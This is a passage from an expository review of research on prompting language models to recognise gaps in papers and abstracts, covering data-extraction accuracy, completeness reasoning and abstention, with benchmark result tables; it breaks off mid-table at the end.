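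GPT-4o rated 24 of the 75 trials as low risk overall. Under the rules in the prompt, that required a low rating in all seven domains, including incomplete outcome data, but a methods section rarely shows how many people dropped out. The model must therefore have filled in missing information for some of these trials or disregarded the rules. The rules were also faulty because they did not mention "insufficient information". Read literally, they made a trial high risk if it had one such answer and six low ratings. A list with a "not stated" option needs a rule for how that answer affects any score calculated from the list.

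### General instructions to check and specific follow-up questions

None of these experiments compared a list of questions with a prompt that had no questions. Two studies of data extraction come closer to making this comparison, but their results conflict.

*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro filled in tables with data from 36 papers on treating sepsis. The tables covered background details (such as participants and interventions) and outcomes (such as deaths). The researchers tried their original prompt, the same prompt with "Let's think step by step" added, and a self-reflection version that told the model to find problems in its answer and improve it.

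Adding up the errors of all three models in the first of three sessions gives the following shares of the 2,136 table cells filled in under each prompt:

| | In the paper but not extracted | Incorrect | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 14.0% | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| Step by step | 15.3% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Self-reflection | 13.0% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

The models mostly erred by leaving out information that the paper contained, and neither addition made much difference to this. The small improvement with self-reflection came entirely from Gemini's outcome data, where omissions fell from 136 to 73. Elsewhere, omissions rose from 162 to 204. Self-reflection also made each paper take about twice as long or longer.

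Fabrication was rare, accounting for 0.7% to 14.4% of a model's errors with the original prompt over all three sessions, depending on the model and the kind of data. But a model can fabricate a missing detail only where the paper omits it, and most of the cells presumably had an answer in the paper, so these low percentages are only limited reassurance.

The self-reflection prompt never mentioned a particular fact to check. A much older method, ChatExtract, did. Polak and Morgan (2023), in *Extracting Accurate Materials Data from Research Papers with Conversational Language Models*, designed it to collect measurements of materials, and it works as follows:

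1. The model decides whether a sentence contains a value for the property in question.
2. If it does, a program adds the paper's title and the preceding sentence.
3. If this passage gives a single value, the prompt asks separately for the value, the unit and the material, and allows for any of them to be missing.
4. If the passage gives several values, the model puts them in a table. It then answers yes-or-no questions about whether each entry is really in the text. The questions suggest that the table may contain mistakes, and the prompt supplies the passage again each time.
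5. A negative answer leads the program to discard the data.

The researchers tested this on 100 sentences that gave a material's bulk modulus (its resistance to compression) and 1,912 that contained only other numbers. With the follow-up questions, 90.8% of the entries GPT-4 extracted were correct, and it found 87.7% of the 179 real data points. Without them, 42.7% of its entries were correct. These figures imply about 16 wrong entries with the questions and more than 200 without them. For GPT-3.5, removing the questions lowered the share of correct entries from 70.1% to 26.5%. Most of the additional errors were values the models invented for sentences that gave none.

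The request for a table already allowed for missing data, so permission to report a gap cannot explain the difference. That makes ChatExtract some of the best evidence that specific questions help. But it doesn't isolate their effect, because the follow-ups also raised doubts about the table and showed the model the passage again. Polak and Morgan didn't compare the follow-ups with a general instruction to check. The questions also came after the model had drafted an answer, and both models tested are now several generations old.

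The follow-up questions also removed some correct entries, and the models generally found more of the real data without them. GPT-3.5 missed even more when the researchers put each question to it in a new conversation, where it could not see its earlier answers. The share of real data points it found fell by about 11 points, to 54.7%. Asking questions separately helped Claude with RoB 2 but made GPT-3.5 perform worse here, perhaps because a follow-up about a table entry makes less sense without the conversation that produced it.

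### Gaps that are not on the list

Recent models handle such lists much better. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. With a prompt written by an expert, GPT-5.5 correctly extracted 95.7% of the required details from 18 papers on how calcium binds to a heart protein. The models almost always found the measurements, but they identified which form of the protein a measurement described in only 80.7% of cases. A list should therefore include questions about what each number refers to, as well as its value.

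In a further test, the models checked ten articles on lab-grown brain tissue against 23 reporting criteria, giving a supporting quotation for each answer. They agreed with two human reviewers in 81.1% of cases on average, slightly more often than the reviewers agreed with each other (79.1%). The models also repeated the check, and inconsistent answers can serve as a warning. Where the reviewers agreed, a model matched them in 93.2% of cases when it gave the same answer all five times, but in only 65.0% when its answers split four to one.

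One of the ten articles was a concept paper, so many of the 23 criteria made little sense for it. Only Opus 4.7 pointed this out without being asked. The other models applied the criteria as usual. None of the criteria covered the type of article, so nothing in the list prompted the models to mention it.

The same would happen with the insomnia abstract. The list at the start of this section has no question about how the researchers measured sleep, although "sleep improved" could be based on a diary, a questionnaire or a wristband. A model could answer all seven questions correctly without telling the reader that this information is missing. Tailoring the list to the task reduces the problem. The task-specific guidelines in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* raised the success rate on incomplete programming problems by about 33 points, an even larger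 gain than on maths problems. A longer list also covers more gaps, but only those its writer anticipated.

### Abstracts and other short texts

Most of these studies used full papers. An abstract omits far more, and readers often can't infer anything about the study from what it leaves out. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, show how a model can mishandle these omissions. They had ChatGPT and Gemini score 58 published articles by the criteria of the UK's national research assessment, sometimes from the full text and sometimes from only the title and abstract.

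The researchers read a sample of the reviews, covering 15 articles, and found that GPT-4o did not seem to allow for how little an abstract contains. It sometimes criticised a study for lacking things that the full article provided. One review asked for "more detailed discussions about the sample size, participant characteristics, data coding methods", all of which the article described. Average scores for individual articles went as low as 2.13 out of 4 when ChatGPT was given only the title and abstract, but no lower than 2.89 when it was given more of the text.

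The prompt probably contributed to this mistake. The instruction was to "score this article" even when the text was only an abstract, and there were no questions about what the abstract stated. Langfeldt and colleagues give examples of the mistake but no rate, so it is unclear how common it was. The model identified real gaps in the abstract but attributed them to the study. It would have been correct to write, for example, that the abstract did not state the sample size.

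No published experiment appears to have given models the same abstracts, with the same permission to answer "not stated", and varied only the guiding questions. ChatExtract's three-sentence passages and the methods sections that Rose and colleagues used are the nearest substitutes. The seven questions about the insomnia trial would not suit such an experiment, because a model that always answered "not stated" would get five of them right.

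## Asking what the source covers before treating silence as "no"

The seven questions about the insomnia trial ask what the abstract states. A reader may instead want to know about the trial itself, such as whether the app had side effects. The abstract doesn't mention any, and a model could wrongly answer, "No, the app had no side effects." This is also gap-filling, but it is harder to recognise than an invented dropout count because the model appears to have checked the text and found nothing.

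Sometimes "no" is the right answer. If a trial report has a table of every side effect the researchers recorded, and headaches aren't in it, a reader can conclude that they recorded no headaches. Whether silence supports "no" depends on what the source covers, and Min and colleagues give a formal rule for this. Let S(q) be the scope of the question and S(E) the scope that the evidence claims to cover. If nothing in the evidence supports a "yes", then:

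answer = "no" if the evidence covers S(E) completely and S(q) ⊆ S(E)

answer = "unknown" otherwise

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in S(q) is also in S(E). A list of example side effects fails the rule because it isn't complete. A complete list of serious side effects also fails if the question is about headaches, because most headaches aren't serious enough to be listed.

### Open and closed worlds

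The rule comes from an old problem with databases. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) explains it with a small database that lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland and gives no other citizenship. Under the closed-world assumption, anything missing from the database is false, so the answer to whether she was an Australian citizen is "no". Under the open-world assumption, anything missing is unknown.

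A closed world suits a company's staff database, which should contain every employee, but not a general collection of facts. The example database also omits Curie's French citizenship, so a closed-world system would wrongly answer that she was not French. An open-world system avoids this mistake, but it can never treat a missing fact as a "no", even when the data are complete. Database designers therefore often compromise by declaring certain parts complete. If the list of people Curie advised is declared complete, anyone missing from it was not her advisee.

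Ordinary prose rarely has labels like this, so readers infer completeness from what a writer would normally mention. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Curie brought her daughters Irène and Eve to school. Most readers would conclude that she had no other children, although the sentence doesn't say so. Such inferences are often right. Language models learn from text written for readers who make these inferences, so the models may well make them too.

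### What an abstract's silence is worth

An abstract that doesn't mention side effects is poor evidence that there were none. Bernal-Delgado and Fisher (2008), in *Abstracts in high profile journals often fail to report harm*, examined 363 randomised trials published in leading medical journals in 2003. Of the 243 articles that reported harm in the main text, 46.5% left it out of the abstract. Even when the harm was statistically significant, about a quarter of the abstracts omitted it. These trials are old, but *Evaluating the completeness of the reporting of abstracts*, which covers ten nursing journals, still lists harms among the poorly reported items in abstracts published since 2009.

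The full paper may not settle the question either. In *Reporting of Adverse Events in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Insomnia*, Condon, Maurer and Kyle reviewed 99 trials of the standard psychological treatment for insomnia and found that 67.7% did not address adverse events. Only 7.1% met all five of the reviewers' criteria for reporting them. If a trial's researchers never asked participants about side effects, even a complete account of its results would not show that there were none.

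An abstract can also mention side effects without covering the whole question. Jansson‐Fröjmark and Sunnhed (2024), in *Smartphone application‐delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia with telephone support*, tested a sleep app on 64 people. Their abstract reports "few treatment‐impeding adverse events", which covers only events that interfered with treatment. A model asked whether the app made people tired during the day should still answer "not stated".

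### How CROWN-QA tests the rule

Min and colleagues built CROWN-QA to test whether models follow this rule. Its main part has 2,500 synthetic pairs on five subjects, including drug contraindications, grant eligibility and conference proceedings. In one pair, the question is whether an invented conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both versions list the same three titles, and none contains the phrase. The right answer is "no" when the titles come from the conference's "master index" and "unknown" when they come from its "highlights digest".

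Half the pairs contrast a complete source with a partial one in this way. The other half contrast it with a source that is complete for the wrong scope, such as an index of main-track papers when the question is about every track. The texts express coverage in four ways:

- explicitly, as in "this is the complete list"
- in a paraphrase, such as "the official registry of all" the items
- implicitly, through the type of source, such as a master index or a highlights digest
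- misleadingly, by mentioning a complete source without establishing that the evidence shown is complete

The researchers gave these texts to three fairly small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, under seven prompts. In the simplest, they asked only whether the item's absence justified a negative answer. Four prompts included the rule, and three of those each added step-by-step reasoning, an instruction to answer "unknown" when uncertain, or a second pass in which the model checked its first answer.

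The remaining two prompts were structured. They had the model fill in three fields before the answer:

1. the scope of the question
2. what the evidence covers, and whether that coverage is complete, partial or unspecified
3. whether the evidence is complete for the question (true or false)

A program then converted "true" into "no" and "false" into "unknown". One of the structured prompts also told the model to reason step by step and phrased the three points as questions.

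This is the closest test so far of guiding questions against a plain instruction. The structured prompts didn't state the rule separately, but their field instructions repeated its substance, and every prompt let the model report that the answer was unknown. The comparison is imperfect because the structured prompts also changed the answer's format and made the model write more than the rule alone did.

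### Three questions against a plain rule

In the table, the number before each slash is the percentage of cases where the model answered "no" without complete coverage (its unsupported-answer rate). The number after it is the percentage where it answered "unknown" despite complete coverage (its needless-abstention rate).

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 40.8 / 11.8 | 37.2 / 21.6 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
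| Rule | 13.3 / 19.6 | 26.9 / 13.2 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule, "unknown" if uncertain | 12.1 / 21.7 | 13.0 / 30.6 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rule, second check | 16.6 / 13.1 | 8.8 / 42.3 | 51.8 / 2.0 |
| Rule, step by step | 12.4 / 7.8 | 27.9 / 4.4 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Structured | 13.3 / 11.0 | 20.4 / 14.0 | 55.6 / 1.9 |
| Structured, step by step | 17.6 / 6.6 | 24.6 / 4.0 | 40.3 / 1.6 |

Without the rule, all three models too often treated silence as "no". Stating the rule substantially reduced unsupported answers and raised the share of pairs the models got right by 17 to 27 percentage points. Much of the benefit came from telling the model what to do, as with the plain instructions discussed earlier.

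Compared with the rule alone, the structured prompt cut Haiku's needless "unknown" answers from 19.6% to 11.0% and left its unsupported answers unchanged at 13.3%. It helped Qwen modestly, lowering unsupported answers from 26.9% to 20.4% with little change in needless "unknown" answers. It made Gemma's results worse, raising unsupported answers from 44.6% to 55.6% and lowering the share of pairs Gemma got right from 50.5% to 42.6%. Gemma's discrimination (d') didn't fall, so the structured prompt seems mainly to have made it more likely to answer "no", which it already did too often.

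On these synthetic pairs, the structured prompt looks less useful when both prompts include step-by-step reasoning. The three questions then raised Qwen's share of correct pairs from 68.1% to 71.9% but lowered Haiku's from 79.8% to 75.9% and Gemma's from 70.9% to 58.3%. For all three models, the rule plus a general instruction to reason worked better than the rule plus the three questions without reasoning.

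Instructions to be cautious did not substitute for asking what the source covers. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" when uncertain halved its unsupported answers but more than doubled its needless "unknown" answers. The second check shifted Qwen even further towards "unknown" but shifted Gemma away from it.

### Sources that are only implicitly partial

The models are much weaker on pairs that contrast a complete source with a partial one than on average. The next table gives the percentage of these pairs that each model got right, first with the rule alone and then with the structured prompt.

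| How the text expresses coverage | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly | 97.8 → 94.6 | 58.8 → 85.0 | 49.8 → 22.4 |
| In a paraphrase | 99.4 → 99.7 | 70.0 → 79.2 | 42.8 → 16.9 |
| Implicitly | 10.6 → 17.6 | 9.6 → 7.7 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Misleadingly | 57.1 → 69.6 | 39.7 → 65.1 | 40.7 → 28.8 |

Haiku was almost perfect when the text stated its coverage. When only the type of source indicated the coverage, no model did as well as random guessing (about 25%). The models usually classified a master index correctly as complete, but they also treated a highlights digest as complete. Across the four main prompts (no rule, the rule with and without reasoning, and the structured prompt without reasoning), they answered at least 82% of the implicitly complete cases correctly and at most 27.9% of the implicitly partial ones.

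This result matters more for abstracts than any other in the study. The insomnia abstract doesn't warn readers that it leaves things out, so a model has to know already that abstracts do this. The nearest equivalent in CROWN-QA is a source described as a "briefing summary". Under the four main prompts, no model answered more than 23.1% of those cases correctly, and Haiku answered only 11.5% correctly with the structured prompt.

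The best score on implicitly partial sources across all seven prompts was 57.7%, from Qwen with the second check. But with that check, Qwen got only 53.8% of the implicitly complete cases right, so it answered "unknown" about equally often for both kinds of source.

Phrases such as "activity feed", which the benchmark also counts as partial, are arguably open to some interpretation. Min and colleagues derived the correct answers from how they had built each text, and checked a sample by hand, but they did not measure how ordinary readers would answer. Still, the results were poor for all four types of partial source, including the highlights digest, which few people would take for a complete list.

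Reasoning through the three questions could reduce accuracy when the text misleadingly mentioned a complete source. On the partial versions of these texts, adding step-by-step reasoning to the structured prompt lowered accuracy by 37 points for Haiku and 30 for Qwen, but raised it by 20 for Gemma. Perhaps the reasoning gave Haiku and Qwen more chances to confuse the complete source, which the text mentioned prominently, with the partial one they were given.

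### Which answer goes wrong first

The structured prompt's fields can show where a wrong answer begins. Min and colleagues used a program to compare each field with the benchmark's record and find the earliest mistake.

| Earliest wrong field | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the question | 23.9% | 24.4% | 26.7% |
| What the evidence covers | 45.4% | 50.1% | 72.0% |
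| Final verdict | 30.7% | 25.5% | 1.3% |

The most common mistake was misdescribing the evidence, for example by calling a partial source complete. A model that does this can apply the rule correctly and still answer "no". Gemma's first mistake was hardly ever in the verdict itself. The fields record what a model wrote, not necessarily how it reached its answer, but readers can still check them. If the model describes the insomnia abstract as a complete record of the trial's side effects, the mistake is easy to see.

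### Conference proceedings and drug labels

CROWN-QA also includes 533 sets based on real documents. In 266 of them, the question is whether a phrase appears in any title in two collections of conference papers. The model receives all the titles from both collections, all the titles from one, or a selection from both. The phrase never appears, so the correct answer is "no" when the model has all the titles from both collections and "unknown" otherwise. The table shows how often each model correctly answered "unknown" when given the selection and, in brackets, "no" when given all the titles from both.

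| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 3.0% (99.2%) | 100% (0%) | 0% (99.6%) |
| Rule, step by step | 27.8% (100%) | 66.5% (88.7%) | 3.4% (100%) |
| Structured | 12.0% (95.5%) | 91.7% (93.2%) | 1.9% (100%) |
| Structured, step by step | 47.4% (100%) | 75.2% (97.4%) | 8.3% (100%) |

The questions helped more here than on the synthetic pairs. With the rule alone, Qwen answered "unknown" every time, but with the structured prompt it distinguished the full lists from the selection in most cases. When both prompts included reasoning, the questions improved all three models' answers about the selection without worsening their answers about the full lists. When the models saw only one of the two collections, Haiku correctly answered "unknown" in 32.7% of cases with the rule alone and in all of them with the structured prompt, while Gemma went from 0% to 98.9%.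 But adding reasoning to the rule had nearly the same effect, raising Haiku to 98.1% and Gemma to 93.6%.

Asking about coverage may help more with real documents, where a model has to work out what the source covers from headings and boundaries, than with synthetic texts, which usually describe the source in a single sentence. But Haiku still treated the selection as complete more than half the time, and Gemma nearly always did.

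The other real documents were drug labels. One question asks whether the warnings section of the label for atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model is given the whole section, one subsection, or the label's opening highlights, which include a statement that they don't contain all the information needed to use the drug. When given the highlights, Haiku took that statement into account only 19.9% of the time with the rule alone, but 95.9% of the time with the structured prompt. The structured prompt also lowered Haiku's rate of correct "no" answers about the whole section from 99.3% to 91.4%. So when a document states that it is incomplete, asking about coverage can make a model more likely to use that information.

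### Questionnaires and unmentioned findings

Lists of questions can also encourage models to treat silence as "no". Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, had GPT-5.4 models fill in the same form from hospital discharge summaries under three prompts. One described the task in prose, one told the model to find and quote the relevant passages first, and one was a questionnaire covering each field of the form. For 17 of the items, the model could answer "yes", "no" or "not documented".

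Across 6,500 summaries, when the prompts led the smaller model to different answers, those answers were "yes" and "no" only 1.9% of the time, and "no" and "not documented" 68.6% of the time. The larger model also had difficulty separating "no" from "not documented". On 1,500 summaries, the typical agreement between its prompts (kappa) rose from 0.68 to 0.91 when Murin merged the two answers.

With the questionnaire, the model also seemed more likely than with the quote-first prompt to treat silence as a reassuring finding. When a summary didn't assess the patient's mental state, the model more often recorded that state as "intact", even after an automated revision had cut the questionnaire's most systematic disagreements with the other prompts from 547 to 75. Nobody checked the answers against the summaries by hand, so the study shows where the prompts disagreed but not which answers were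 wrong. The results still suggest asking for the evidence before offering "no" as an answer. Murin also proposes a separate field for whether the document mentions the subject at all. For the insomnia trial, that would mean first asking "Does the abstract mention side effects?" and, only if it does, asking what it says about them.

### Telling the model what the source covers

Someone who knows that every document is an abstract can state in the prompt what the documents cover. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested how well models follow such statements. In one scenario, software must pass its tests and be approved before anyone may deploy it. The record shows that it passed the tests but doesn't mention approval. The facts stay the same across versions of the prompt, which state either that missing facts are unknown, that they are false, or that they are false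 only if they belong to a listed kind.

The table covers the 192 scenarios in which the right answer depends on that statement. The last two columns are for prompts that listed which kinds of fact were complete.

| | Right under all three statements | Correct "false" where complete | Correct "unknown" where incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100% |
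| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |

Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect results show that the task is clear enough to solve. Most of the other models answered "unknown" even when the prompt stated that the relevant information was complete, which is the opposite of the mistake models made in CROWN-QA. Four of the six models never treated silence as "false" when the prompt left the information incomplete.

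That is the case that matters for an abstract. A prompt for the insomnia trial could say: "This is an abstract and leaves out most details of the trial. If it does not mention something, write 'not stated', never 'no'." ClosureBench uses formal rules and different models from CROWN-QA, so comparing them doesn't directly show that telling a model what a source covers works better than asking it. But telling the model avoids the step where the models in CROWN-QA most often went wrong. With a mixed collection of abstracts, full papers and complete tables of side effects, no single statement would be true of every document, so the prompt would still have to ask what each one covers.

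## Having the model list what it needs to know

A list written in advance covers only the gaps its writer thought of. The model can write the list instead, if the prompt tells it to work out what an answer would require and then check whether it has each item. *SQuARE* (Fleischer, Berchansky and colleagues, 2025) had models write and answer their own side questions to get more answers right, much as Self-Ask did. Three newer methods use the model's own list to decide whether it should answer.

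### Working back from the answer

Reverse thinking needs only a prompt. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Thinking Enhances Missing Information Detection in Large Language Models*, have the model start from the goal and work back to what it depends on. Paraphrased, their instructions are:

1. State what the question asks for and what a complete solution would need.
2. Working backwards from the solution, list every condition it depends on and the information each condition requires.
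3. Mark each condition as available, derivable or missing, and say where the problem gives it, how to derive it, or what exactly is missing.

If any condition is missing, the problem is incomplete. In formal terms, let A be the information in the problem and G the goal. The model looks for the smallest set M of extra premises such that

A ∪ M ⊢ G

which means that G follows from A and M together. If M is empty, nothing is missing.

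Suppose someone asks whether the sleep app worked better than usual care. An invented reply for the insomnia abstract might read:

> Goal: compare the change in sleep between the two groups.
> 1. How the researchers measured sleep: missing.
> 2. Change in the app group: missing. The abstract reports an improvement but not its size.
> 3. Change in the usual-care group: missing.
> 4. When they took the measurements: available ("after eight weeks").
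>
> A direct comparison of the groups would replace items 2 and 3, but the abstract has none.

The first item is the gap that the seven handwritten questions did not cover. It appears here because comparing two changes in sleep requires some measure of sleep. The "derivable" label should also keep a model from reporting a dropout count as missing when it could get the count by subtraction.

Liu and colleagues tested the prompt on 105 school maths problems from GSM8K and 101 harder ones from the MATH benchmark. People had removed necessary information from 52 of the school problems and 39 of the harder ones. With and without the reverse prompt, the models had to judge whether information was missing, so being allowed to report a gap can't explain the difference. Each cell gives the result without the prompt and then with it.

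| | Incomplete problems flagged | Complete problems wrongly flagged | Discrimination (d') |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 30.8% → 82.7% | 41.5% → 37.7% | −0.29 → 1.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3, GSM8K | 84.6% → 92.3% | 22.6% → 3.8% | 1.77 → 3.20 |
| GPT-5, GSM8K | 90.4% → 94.2% | 3.8% → 1.9% | 3.08 → 3.65 |
| GPT-3.5, MATH | 20.5% → 59.0% | 19.4% → 24.2% | 0.04 → 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3, MATH | 59.0% → 69.2% | 17.7% → 1.6% | 1.15 → 2.64 |
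| GPT-5, MATH | 61.5% → 76.9% | 6.5% → 1.6% | 1.81 → 2.88 |

For DeepSeek-V3 on the MATH problems, the paper prints 60.5% and 79.4% in the first column, but its overall scores imply the lower figures shown here.

Discrimination rose in all six comparisons. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 both missed fewer incomplete problems and wrongly flagged fewer complete ones. A general increase in caution could not explain both improvements, because it would not reduce wrong flags. The numbers are small, though. On the MATH problems, GPT-5 flagged six more of the 39 incomplete problems and wrongly flagged three fewer of the 62 complete ones. On the school problems, it flagged two more incomplete problems and wrongly flagged one fewer complete problem.

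It is also unclear how much the list itself contributed. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 without the step that extracts the conditions, it gave four fewer correct verdicts out of 101. Without the step that restructures the problem, it gave eight fewer. A maths problem also has one exact answer, which determines what a solution needs. A model asked to "describe the methods" of a trial has no such limit and could keep adding conditions indefinitely.

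The model probably has to list what it needs to know before it decides whether it can answer, because a decision made first can't use any analysis that follows it. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, told a small model, Gemma-4-E2B, to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This was one prompt on one model.

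### Invented gaps

A model that has to look for gaps may report some that don't exist. Liu and colleagues list this among their method's typical failures. In problems about proportions, for instance, models reported a value as missing when they could have derived it from the others.

Liu and colleagues also give a formula that makes such false alarms look rare. If α is the model's accuracy at listing conditions and β its accuracy at checking them, they put the chance of wrongly flagging a complete problem at no more than (1 − α)(1 − β). This can't be right in general. With α = 1 the limit is zero, but a model can list every condition correctly and still mark an available one as missing. If the model checks n conditions and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

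1 − βⁿ

A longer list gives the model more chances to report missing information when nothing is missing. If it checks each condition with 95% accuracy and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report is 23% for five conditions and 40% for ten.

Models can also ask for things the answer doesn't need, such as the name of the sleep app. Studies of the questions models ask users suggest this is common. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), models had to identify a target and could ask for clarification, but only 42% of Qwen-72B's questions were relevant to the task. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that Gemini-2.5-Flash asked comparatively many questions about unclear programming requests, but that many of those questions missed the key ambiguities.

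It is sometimes debatable whether a model has invented a gap. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, give the example of a question about how much Metallica earned from their 2004 tour. According to the text, the band's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. In one run, a model judged the text insufficient because the text didn't separate tour income from other income. In another run, it accepted $43.1 million as the answer. The second result matches the answer key, though the first is correct by accounting standards.

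### Checking a claimed gap against the text

Jain and Garimella designed their method, Identify-then-Verify, to catch invented gaps before they affect the verdict:

1. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives the text and the question and has to name whatever information is missing. It does this five times, with some randomness so that the replies vary.
2. A program converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and selects the reply most similar, on average, to the others. "The year isn't mentioned" and "the date is missing" therefore count as much the same claim.
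3. A stronger model, GPT-4o, checks whether the text really lacks the information named in the selected reply. If it finds the information, the verdict is "sufficient", and otherwise "insufficient".

If the five replies have too little in common, the method can default to "insufficient". Five was a practical choice because the share of questions on which runs contradicted each other rose sharply from one run to two and levelled off after four.

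Suppose the question about the insomnia abstract is how many people took part, and the selected reply wrongly claims that the number is missing. GPT-4o would find "120 adults" and overrule the reply. But the check covers only the gap named in the first step, so it does little to catch gaps that the small model overlooked.

Jain and Garimella compared this with two single-prompt methods. In one, called the auto-rater, GPT-4o sees a worked example and then judges directly whether the text is sufficient. In the other, MIGRES, the model answers the question or replies "unanswerable" and summarises what is missing. Both let the model report a gap, so this comparison is fairer than one against a prompt that requires an answer. The researchers also tried to remove questions that GPT-4o could answer without the text, which made up more than two thirds of those in HotpotQA. The table gives the percentage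 of correct verdicts.

| | Auto-rater | MIGRES | Identify-then-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (facts from several passages) | 84.0 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (same) | 87.8 | 85.9 | 89.3 |
| MuSiQue-Full (longer chains of facts) | 59.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 |
| BBC (inferential questions) | 63.9 | 66.9 | 78.8 |
| Yelp (same) | 61.8 | 56.4 | 68.5 |
| Reddit (same) | 59.5 | 58.2 | 69.7 |
| SQuAD v2 (literal answers) | 82.9 | 82.1 | 69.5 |
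| FaithEval (same) | 78.1 | 69.0 | 57.6 |

The method helped most with inferential questions, whose answers the text supports but doesn't state. In one example, a text describes a scheme that lets local authorities keep part of the business rates they collect. When asked for the scheme's purpose, a model with a simple prompt judged the text insufficient because nothing in it was labeled "purpose". The method beat the better of the two simpler methods by about 12 points on the BBC questions, 10 on Reddit and 7 on Yelp. Each set has only about 160 to 300 questions, so the results, especially the one on Yelp, could be partly due to luck.

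On SQuAD v2 and FaithEval, the method did much worse than asking GPT-4o directly. By default, the check accepts reasonable inferences as evidence that the information is there, but FaithEval counts them as errors. One FaithEval question is who owns the rail lines in Victoria. The researchers who built the benchmark had deleted the words saying that the government owned them, leaving only a list of the companies that run the trains. The check is meant to verify that information is missing, but it filled this gap by inferring that the operators presumably own the lines, and it called the text sufficient.

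Telling the checker to require an explicit match raised accuracy to 84.1% on SQuAD v2 and 90.2% on FaithEval, above both simpler methods. But Jain and Garimella tested FaithEval only on texts that lack the answer, so a checker that always replied "insufficient" would score 100%. They added the explicit-match requirement after seeing where the default version failed, and they report its results only for these two datasets, not for the inferential questions on which the default version did well.

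The pattern might therefore come partly from response bias. A lenient check pushes verdicts towards "sufficient", which helps where simpler prompts lead the model to report gaps that aren't there and hurts where the answer key is literal. A strict check does the opposite. Separate error rates for sufficient and insufficient texts would show whether bias is involved, but the main results give only overall accuracy. The researchers also didn't let the auto-rater vote over five attempts, so it is hard to separate the benefit of asking what is missing from the benefit of asking several times.

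The final check reduced errors by up to 37% compared with stopping after the second step, depending on the dataset. Some of this improvement may reflect GPT-4o's greater ability.

The strict version looks like the better default for someone reading abstracts. If a review needs the number of dropouts, its table should not include an inferred number, even a reasonable one.

### Answering only when confident

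Chain-of-Self-Questioning, which Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, introduced, also starts with a list but relies on the model's confidence instead of a text. Its main version works as follows:

1. The model lists the separate pieces of information it would need to answer correctly, without answering yet.
2. For each item, a new prompt asks the model to state the fact it would rely on and its confidence in that fact from 0 to 100.
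3. A program averages the confidence scores. If the average reaches a threshold, the model receives the accepted facts and answers the question. If not, the program records "I don't know."

With m items and confidence scores s₁ to sₘ on a scale from 0 to 1, the model may answer when

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) ÷ m ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold, set at 0.90 for the main results.

An average can hide a single missing fact. If a model gives nine items a score of 0.95 and one a score of 0.45, the average is 0.90, which is high enough for the model to go on to answer. Two variants are meant to prevent this. Critical-CoSQ has the model mark which items are essential and averages only those. Adaptive-CoSQ also requires every essential item to score at least 0.40, but the item scoring 0.45 would still pass.

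The second step would be risky with a document because the step gives the model no "not stated" option. When a model is asked what fact it would rely on for the number of dropouts, it has to write one, perhaps "Eleven participants dropped out", before it gives its confidence. If the average confidence then passes the threshold, the invented number could appear in the next prompt as an accepted fact.

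Madiraju's main experiment added unsupported statements to maths questions, some of them usable in a calculation and others not. When a question mentioned that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for a total in dollars, the model replied that the problem gave no financial information. When the question instead mentioned that Jones sold each item for $3, the model calculated $42 without comment. Across four models, usable statements made models 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to flag a problem as unanswerable. Accepting the price was a fair reading of the question because the user had supplied it. That justification doesn't apply when the model has written the number itself, but the model may be just as likely to use it.

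### What withholding answers at random would achieve

Şenol tested the method on eleven models, ranging from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5, using 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Şenol also tested five of the models on 300 open questions from Natural Questions, a set of ordinary factual queries. The baseline was a chain-of-thought prompt that required an answer every time.

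On TruthfulQA, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions, and the model answered 87.6% of questions. Part of this fall comes simply from answering fewer questions. Withholding 12.4% of the baseline's answers at random would reduce wrong answers to 11.5% of all questions (0.876 × 13.1%). The table includes this calculation for both tests, and all its figures are percentages of all questions.

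| | Answer rate | Wrong | Right |
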